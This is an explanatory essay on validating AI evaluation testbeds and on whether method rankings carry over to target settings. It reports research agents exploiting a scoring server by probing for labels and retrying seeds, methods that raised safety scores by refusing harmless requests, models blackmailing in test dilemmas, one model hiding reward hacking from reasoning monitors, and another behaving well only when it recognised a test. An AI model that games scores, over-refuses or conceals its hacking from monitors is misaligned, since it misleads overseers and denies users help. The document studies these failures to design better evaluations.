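Choosing from a fixed list of methods is safer than searching for new ones. The selection formula given earlier treats methods as random draws, so a higher testbed score always predicts a higher target score, if only slightly. In a search, each new method builds on whatever raised the last score, and small bonuses unrelated to quality can add up until they outweigh differences in quality.

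Optimising methods against a testbed can raise their target scores if genuine improvement is the easiest way to score well on the testbed. Researchers tuned image classifiers to ImageNet for years, and the models still ranked in almost the same order on new photographs. A team can't use a correlation measured on older methods to predict whether its own optimisation will raise the target score.

### A constant answer at the top of the leaderboard

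Leaderboards scored by an LLM judge provide an extreme case. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every instruction. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that grew out of AlpacaFarm, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Each score was among the highest on its leaderboard.

The AlpacaEval figure includes a correction for judges' preference for long answers, but that correction did not stop an exploit that relied on another weakness.

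Nobody would deploy a null model, and the researchers present it mainly as a proof of concept. They warn that someone could use a language model to write cheating answers that are harder to notice. The result shows how badly a judge can misrank a system built to fool it, but not how often ordinary development has the same effect.

### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, from April 2026, comes closer to ordinary research, except that AI agents searched for the methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the weak-to-strong problem, in which a strong student learns from a weak teacher's labels. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, small enough for each training run to take less than two hours. The student's task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred.

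The score was the performance gap recovered, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. The agents shared their findings and code, and could send predictions to a scoring server an unlimited number of times.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five further days, or 800 hours of combined work. The search cost about $18,000.

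The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code, retuning the settings but not changing the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it still did twice as well as the human-tuned methods. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.

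The two methods kept their order, but the second-best fell behind the human-tuned methods when the task changed to code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses from before training. This had raised its score on the chat dataset, but the guesses were much weaker on code than on mathematics.

The last test applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training system. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as a different one, which had scored 0.78 in the search. This method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, partly from which answer the student favours, and trains the student on the corrected labels. On the production data, Sonnet 4's preferences between answers were too weak for the method to correct many labels.

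Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew. They had asked it only for a one-letter choice, without letting it reason first. Anthropic adds that the trial used a simple scoring method and a single idea. This is a fair reply. Only one method, apparently not the top one, ran on Sonnet 4, so its failure doesn't establish whether the ranking held or reversed.

### How the agents exploited the score

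The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics dataset, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On code, agents ran the programs against tests to see which were right. They also worked out which programs came from the same language model, and which of these groups contained more correct programs.

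Another trick was to extract the answers from the scoring server. An agent changed its prediction for one test example, left the others alone, and submitted both versions. Whichever scored higher contained the correct label. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. Some agents also trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the model that scored highest by luck, and used it to train the next one.

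Wen and colleagues had tried to make the datasets hard to exploit, but they had predicted none of this. They disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of search.

The usual safeguard, a test set drawn from a different source, also failed on mathematics and code. It contained the same patterns as the training data, so methods that exploited those patterns did well on it too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

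The 0.97 deserves some caution because the agents could query the chat test set without limit while they searched. The 0.94 and 0.47 are better evidence because they come from methods the agents had developed on another task.

### Ten failures and several benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a search that was harder to exploit. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce one fault at a time from a set of ten, which included deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

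The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the researchers computed

share of gap closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score),

where "untrained" means without the agents' training. They then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. A method that closes 50% on all three gets 50% either way, so the geometric mean ranks it first. If a method fails to improve even one benchmark, its whole score is zero.

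Agents knew the benchmarks' names but saw no examples from them. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't extract answers one at a time. A monitor read each method's code before training began, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities. The researchers also kept one extra benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents.

For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. For the remaining tests, the researchers chose whichever of each fault's leading methods did best on that benchmark. The chosen methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In audits with Petri, an automated auditing tool, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length.

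Some of the improvement may have come from sacrificing usefulness. Scores for following precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

After the search, another monitor examined the agents' work and flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. None of these attempts produced a method that the researchers reported. In two-thirds of them, the agent re-evaluated or retrained the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard.

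Luck also inflates the winning score in an honest search. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would look about 5 points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues raise this problem with their comparison with 28 human researchers, whose best ideas did worse than the agents' on all seven faults the researchers tackled. The researchers also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

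### Which safeguards made the difference?

The August gains carried over to larger models, while the April method produced almost no gain on Sonnet 4. The two studies differed in several ways.

| | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Score during the search | One chat dataset | Three to five benchmarks, combined by geometric mean |
| What the agents submitted | Predictions, without limit | Trained models |
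| Other tests at the same size | Mathematics and code | A hidden benchmark and Petri audits |
| Test on a larger model | One method, on Sonnet 4 | One method per fault, on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger |

They also addressed different problems, and the move to Sonnet 4 changed the data and the training system as well as the model, so the comparison can't show which safeguard mattered.

Chen and colleagues tested one of the differences directly by scoring some searches on a single benchmark. In a search on hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it had trained for. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it did worse than no training.

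In a repeat of the experiment, three teams of eight agents tried to make a model refuse harmful requests, each team using a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On tests that a team hadn't seen, its winning method changed the average score by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A leaderboard based on one benchmark would have placed these winning methods far above the untrained model, even though they practically tied with it on the other tests.

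An easy way to score well was to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. On HarmBench, one of the three benchmarks, the methods that refused too often closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed a check on harmless requests closed 28.6%. The most extreme model from any team answered only 6% of harmless requests, far below the required minimum of 58%.

The same thing happened in a larger search, which used Petri itself as the score and aimed to reduce ten faults together in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 and the best acceptable one got 21.6. Every submission that scored above 21.6 failed the check on needless refusals. The top submission's rating for such refusals was only 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, but the limit was 1.02. Whether the top submission is a better model than the best acceptable one depends on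 how much helpfulness a developer will give up for safety, which the score doesn't measure.

In a similar search, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had optimised for those audits, so the 65% may overstate how close the trained model is to the released one in other situations.

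### Does the top method stay on top?

The tests on larger models compared each chosen method only with no training, so they could have missed a change in the methods' ranking. Suppose a small model scores 40 without training, 60 with method P and 70 with method Q, while a larger model scores 50, 75 and 65 in the same three conditions. Q still helps the larger model, but P helps it more.

The study's best evidence on rank order comes from the original, smaller models. For two faults, Chen and colleagues took methods from four places on the leaderboard and ran 100 Petri audits of each. The table shows the average severity of misbehaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

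| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |

If the untrained models are left out, the leaderboard and the audits rank 11 of the 12 pairs of methods in the same order. The exception is the top two methods on deception, whose difference is within the margin of error. But most of these comparisons are easy because the methods were far apart on the leaderboard. On hidden instructions, reaching the middle of the leaderboard accounted for 6.2 of the 6.6 points of total improvement.

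A team would normally choose among the methods near the top, where these audits provide the least information about the order. Chen and colleagues point out that four methods per fault are too few to tell whether the benefit levels off or just grows too slowly to measure.

There is a clearer reversal at the bottom of the leaderboard. The 1st-percentile method for deception had a positive score, so it had improved every benchmark at least slightly, but in the audits it was significantly worse than the untrained model.

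Two methods from different searches also swapped ranks between the benchmarks and the Petri audits. Chen and colleagues ran extra searches in which the agents could train a method only if a judge found it surprising enough. On sycophancy, the winner of this search beat the ordinary search's winner on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits, where it was barely better than no training. On power-seeking, the two winners had similar benchmark scores, but the surprising method was much safer in the audits. Two faults are too few to show how often such reversals happen, but they do show that using several benchmarks and a geometric mean doesn't rule them out.

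### Training on cases like the test

People can also optimise against a test without an automated search, through their choice of training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented dilemmas in which they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it further on several kinds of data.

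| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

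Apart from their difference in size, the last two datasets are equally good on this test. In a separate automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misalignment on the audit's measures. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such dilemmas risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

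The advice training data was less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools or chance to act. The model could hardly have learned to recognise the test's scenarios from this data, so its improvement more likely reflects a general change.

A released model showed the same problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, although the two models differ in other ways. The audit is only another testbed, so these results don't establish how the datasets would rank in real use.

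### Training on a model's written reasoning

Training can also spoil a measure by removing the evidence it relies on. Cheng (2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) quotes an example from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

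Judged by its reasoning, the late version of this model would have seemed more honest than the early one, but its solutions suggest that it hacked more. If the features that suggest hacking rose in proportion to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that relied on the model's own remarks would have missed about four times as many hacks at the end as at the start.

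In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start. So pressure on the reasoning, rather than longer training, probably caused the silence about hacking.

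## How can a testbed be validated, above all when its target does not exist yet?

A team that can do even a few runs in the target setting can check its testbed directly. Before relying on the testbed to rank other methods, it can compare how some methods rank in both settings. The value of this check depends on which methods the team picks and how it runs them.

### When the team can run the target

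The team should first write down which decision the testbed will inform, which measure of agreement suits that decision and how much agreement would be enough. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models forecast the effects of changing a company, set five criteria for agreement before comparing its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. Its ranking met all five, with a ρ of 0.92 and 89% of pairs in the right order. Setting the criteria first meant that nobody could try several statistics and report only the most favorable.

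The validation panel should include methods that perform similarly, since a testbed is most likely to reverse their order. It should also include different families of methods, because a testbed's errors may favour one family. Extra trials can't make up for a small panel. *REALM* (2025) reports nearly 800 matched pairs of real and simulated robot trials, but they cover only three policies. The trials make the three comparisons between those policies more precise, but they don't show how the simulator would rank a fourth.

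The team then tunes each method separately in each setting. In AlpacaFarm, the best penalty for PPO was ten times larger with human preferences than in simulation, so using the same penalty in both would have put PPO at a disadvantage in one of the two rankings.

Each method also needs several training runs from different random starting points, and enough test trials to separate close scores. *AnyRank* (2026) is a procedure that keeps testing robot policies until it can rank them. On synthetic data in which two of the policies had true scores of 0.35 and 0.45, it needed about 1,000 evaluations. A method based on the Bradley–Terry model completed the ranking only 60% of the time after 2,000 evaluations.

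Even heavily used rankings can be this uncertain, and a testbed can't be shown to preserve an order that isn't known. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the margin of error for the top model ran from 1st place to 29th.

The team should report pairwise accuracy by the size of the gap, in both settings. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two robot policies in nine combinations of scene and task, and its simulator ranked the better policy higher in eight. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, so choosing the wrong policy would have lowered the success rate by only five percentage points. But the simulated rates were 37.5% and 73.75%, which would have looked like a decisive win for the wrong policy. A team that later uses the simulator alone will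 see only the simulated gap, so it needs to know how often gaps of that size have favored the wrong policy.

Every estimate also needs a confidence interval. *RehearsalBench* resampled its set of real changes 2,000 times and got a 95% interval for ρ of 0.50 to 0.92. Leaving out two changes, both at US banks, lowered ρ to 0.73.

Finally, the team should hold some methods out. If the team adjusts the testbed until it ranks the panel correctly, as roboticists have done with their simulators, only methods not used in the adjustment can show whether the improvement is real. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which has language models write shorter benchmarks, checks agreement on held-out models for this reason. The team should repeat the whole check when the models or the types of method change.

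### Eight methods and four runs

Suppose a team has eight methods but can run only four in the target setting. It runs the three that score highest on the testbed, plus one drawn at random from the other five, method D. The scores are invented, and each target score has a standard error of 1 point.

| Method | Family | Testbed score | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Preference training | 74 | 64 |
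| B | Reinforcement learning | 73 | 68 |
| C | Preference training | 71 | 63 |
| D | Supervised fine-tuning | 66 | 60 |
| E | Reinforcement learning | 65 | – |
| F | Preference training | 60 | – |
| G | Supervised fine-tuning | 52 | – |
| H | Reinforcement learning | 45 | – |

The team can conclude that B is probably the best of the four, since it leads A by 4 points with a standard error of about 1.4 on the difference. Adopting the method that ranked first on the testbed would have meant losing those 4 points. The testbed also overestimated the two preference methods by 10 and 8 points, but B and D by only 5 and 6. This may mean that its results are biased toward preference training, which the team could test next.

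The team can't conclude that B is the best of all eight methods. E would beat B if it scored more than 68, which would mean the testbed had understated it by more than 3 points after overstating all four tested methods. That seems unlikely, but four errors are weak evidence. If the eight errors were equally likely to fall in any order, the lowest would belong to an untested method half the time. The team also chose three of the four for their high testbed scores, which tends to select methods that the testbed overrates. H is safer to leave untested, since the testbed would have to understate it by more than 23 points for it to beat B.

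The team also can't expect the testbed to order 83% of future pairs correctly just because it ordered five of these six correctly. The six pairs involve only four methods, so they are not independent, and a random ranking would get all six right one time in 24. If the aim were to validate the testbed for later use, the team would do better to choose four methods from different families, including a close pair, and accept a greater risk of missing the best method.

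### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Real trials can also correct a simulator's scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to combine a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions. For a robot policy or any other method, the estimate is

average simulated score over many trials + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials.

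Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. The team also runs 50 randomly chosen trials both in simulation and on the robot, and the policy succeeds in 76% of them in simulation and 58% on the robot. Subtracting this 18-point gap from 80% gives an estimated real success rate of 62%. The estimate is higher than the 58% measured on the robot because the policy also did worse than usual in simulation on those 50 trials, which suggests they were harder than average.

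Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid however bad the predictions are. Better predictions make the intervals narrower.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tried this on a robot arm that picks up objects (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, 2025). With 60 paired objects and 700 more in simulation, the interval for one policy narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the same precision, the method required over 25% fewer real trials than testing on the robot alone.

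The simulator was useful only where it could predict individual real trials. For that policy, real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72. For a second policy, π₀, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved just over 20% of real trials. When Badithela and colleagues dropped the hardest of the four positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. Apparently the simulator's scores separated the hard position from the easy ones but predicted little else.

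A short calculation shows why. Suppose that real and simulated scores vary equally, that r is their correlation across trials, and that simulation is free. The variance of the estimate, relative to using the real trials alone, is then

2(1 − r).

Below r = 0.5 this is greater than 1, so adding the simulator makes the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the simulated scores by a weight that depends on how well they predict. With the best weight, the relative variance is

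1 − r²,

so a correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the real trials, and a useless simulator does no harm.

Other researchers have since used the approach in a second robot evaluation, *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), and with simulated survey respondents, in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025). Sargent and colleagues extend it to rankings of language models, using human votes to correct an LLM judge. This cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% in their synthetic experiments. They also prove that some randomly chosen human comparisons are always necessary unless the judge is perfect.

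Correcting each method separately removes the unequal errors that reverse rankings. But each method then needs its own real trials, because the correction for one method may be wrong for another. A new method can't be corrected until it has real trials.

### Extrapolating from earlier generations

Many alignment testbeds stand in for models that nobody has built yet, so researchers cannot compare their results with the target's results. One substitute is to treat each past generation of models as the target for the generation before it. If method A has beaten method B in every generation so far, researchers assume that A will beat B in the next.

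The record of past rankings is usually too short to support much confidence. Even if two methods have kept their order through five changes of generation, the chance of a reversal at each change could be as high as 45%, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no reversals (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A ranking can also reverse after holding several times. In Li's comparison of post-training methods, SimPO ranked last at three model sizes and first at the fourth on the strict score.

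Even a clear lead in one setting may not hold in another. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) compares methods for estimating small models' uncertainty. On one dataset, Monte Carlo dropout was almost certainly better than deep ensembles with 50 training examples, but had only a 2% chance of being better with 200. On another dataset, deep ensembles led throughout.

Extrapolation is weakest when a new generation of models has an ability that earlier ones lacked. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising them, and when researchers suppressed that recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. People had predicted such behaviour for years but had seen little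 of it before 2025, so a trend fitted to earlier models would have missed it.

### Finding the same winner in different testbeds

A team can also build several testbeds and trust a method that wins in all of them. *Benchmark^2* (2026) measures this kind of agreement between benchmarks by averaging each one's Kendall's τ with every other benchmark in its field, and counts an average above 0.7 as high.

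How much agreement is worth depends on whether the testbeds make the same mistakes. Suppose each testbed picks the better of two methods 70% of the time. If three testbeds err independently and all pick A, the chance that A is better is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 93%.

If they share all their errors, it is still 70%.

Near-duplicate benchmarks are common. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks, two of which rank models almost identically (ρ = 0.96). Removing one of the two barely changed the overall order (τ = 0.946), but the leading model dropped to fourth because its win had depended on counting much the same evidence twice.

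Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher who led a project to build deceptive model organisms, argues that the diversity of the test models matters more than their resemblance to the target. Someone who wants to know whether a vaccine will work on them should look at a trial with thousands of varied people instead of searching for the person most like them. Similarly, a tool that exposes many different kinds of deceptive model is more likely to work on a new one. Clymer would like to see tools tested on hundreds or thousands of model organisms.

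The comparison with a vaccine trial has a weak point. The patient belongs to the same population as the people in the trial, but a future model that became deceptive by accident doesn't belong to the population of models that researchers trained to be deceptive. Even model organisms with very different faults can share features that come from how researchers made them.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such a mark in 33 organisms built from seven models. Some organisms had false beliefs, some were trained on harmful advice and some hid a secret word. The researchers compared each organism's activations with those of its original model on the first few words of unrelated web text, and the difference often revealed what the organism had been trained on. An AI agent that saw this evidence was more than twice as good at identifying the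 general aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. If a tool works by reading these traces, its success on all 33 organisms is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to 33.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. But when Szablewski and colleagues mixed in equal amounts of unrelated data, activation oracles became clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, more accurate in two and about the same in four. When they retrained their submarine organisms on data generated in a different way, the habit appeared just as often but was harder to detect with most tools.

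They recommend testing every tool on organisms made by many different methods. This supports Clymer's argument but adds a condition: the organisms must also vary in how researchers plant the faults. AuditBench's four training recipes provide some of this variety.

### Arguing from a shared mechanism

A team may be able to explain why A beats B in the testbed and argue that A will beat B in the target for the same reason. It has to show that removing the cause also removes A's lead, that the cause will be present in the target, and that nothing else there will outweigh it. The heart drugs in the CAST trial failed on the last point because they suppressed extra heartbeats as intended but also caused deaths.

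Biologists rely on this kind of argument when they study mice to learn about people, since the two share much of their biology through common ancestry. *On model organisms* explains why the argument often fails for cancer. Disabling one gene typically gives a young, otherwise healthy mouse one specific kind of cancer. Human tumours vary between patients and even within one patient, and they often occur in old people with weak immune systems. A drug that depends on a healthy immune system could therefore look better in mice than in patients.

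Knowing the mechanism can also show that a tool's lead will not carry over. In the study of narrow fine-tuning, the researchers removed the telltale pattern from the organisms' activations. The organisms then did worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, which suggests that the pattern came from overfitting to a narrow topic. If so, the tool should lose its advantage on models with broader training, and the experiment with mixed data largely confirmed this. A team could learn this without access to any future model.

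### Settling for a worst-case bound

If a team can't defend the claim that its testbed ranks methods in the same order as the target would, it can try to make the testbed harder than any plausible target. This can justify relying on a method that passes, but not ranking the methods. Researchers usually make a testbed harder by changing the model, for example by training it to hide its fault. Nanda and colleagues suggest handicapping the researchers instead. To imitate the problem of auditing a superhuman system, researchers could let a weaker model read the audited model's output without reading it themselves.

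Clymer points out that researchers can confirm an organism is deceptive only by catching it deceiving, so every organism they use is one that behavioural tests can expose, unlike the models they worry about most. The testbed is therefore easier than the target for tools that question a model, and a bound of this kind fails for them. Tools that read a model's internal activations don't benefit in the same way, so the bias could also distort a ranking by favouring behavioural tools. This may matter for AuditBench, where the three leading tools all worked through the model's text.

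### Current problems or planted ones?

Interpretability researchers disagree about which testbeds are the best guide to future models. Nanda and colleagues want every project to have a proxy task, an objective test that tracks progress towards a larger goal. Success on a good proxy task would change a researcher's mind about whether the goal is closer.

Their own 2024 work on sparse autoencoders lacked such a test. They judged each new version by how accurately it reconstructed a network's activations, and learned little about whether the tools were useful. Results on practical tasks were often disappointing. For example, classifiers built from autoencoders mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better, and autoencoders did not beat simple steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested.

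For open-ended research, they prefer studying problems in current frontier models to studying toy models or constructed model organisms, which they consider so artificial that a finding may be a quirk of the setup. They welcome organisms built to have one specific property, but doubt the value of a general imitation of a misaligned future model, meant for studying many behaviours at once.

In a comment on the post, another researcher argued that planted problems will usually be more informative, because future systems will differ from current ones in known ways. They will be expensive to evaluate, aware of their situation and possibly scheming. The researcher's example was prefilling, in which an auditor writes the first words of a model's answer to draw out a secret. It works well now, perhaps because current models don't expect it. Researchers could train a model to expect prefilling and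 test whether tools that read activations then work better than prefilling, which might reverse the conclusion drawn from ordinary models.

The reply was that planting a property is a good way to test one narrow prediction, but a real model with a similar problem is better whenever one exists. The commenter agreed that exploration belongs in realistic settings, but still thought work on methods should focus more on model organisms.

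For ranking methods, the commenter's case is strong when there is a specific reason to expect the ranking to flip, as with prefilling. Without such a reason, a planted fault adds artefacts of its own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. It tests tools on a model's ordinary behaviour by measuring how much each tool helps an AI agent predict the results of counterfactual experiments. Researchers can check the predictions by running the experiments, so they don't need to plant a fault. However, this method covers only behaviour that current models show.

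The two kinds of testbed have different weaknesses, so ranking first in both is better evidence for a tool than ranking first in two testbeds of the same kind. If a different tool ranks first in each, the team can add the planted property to an ordinary model in stages and see when the ranking changes. The team would then know which fact about future models its choice of tool depends on.
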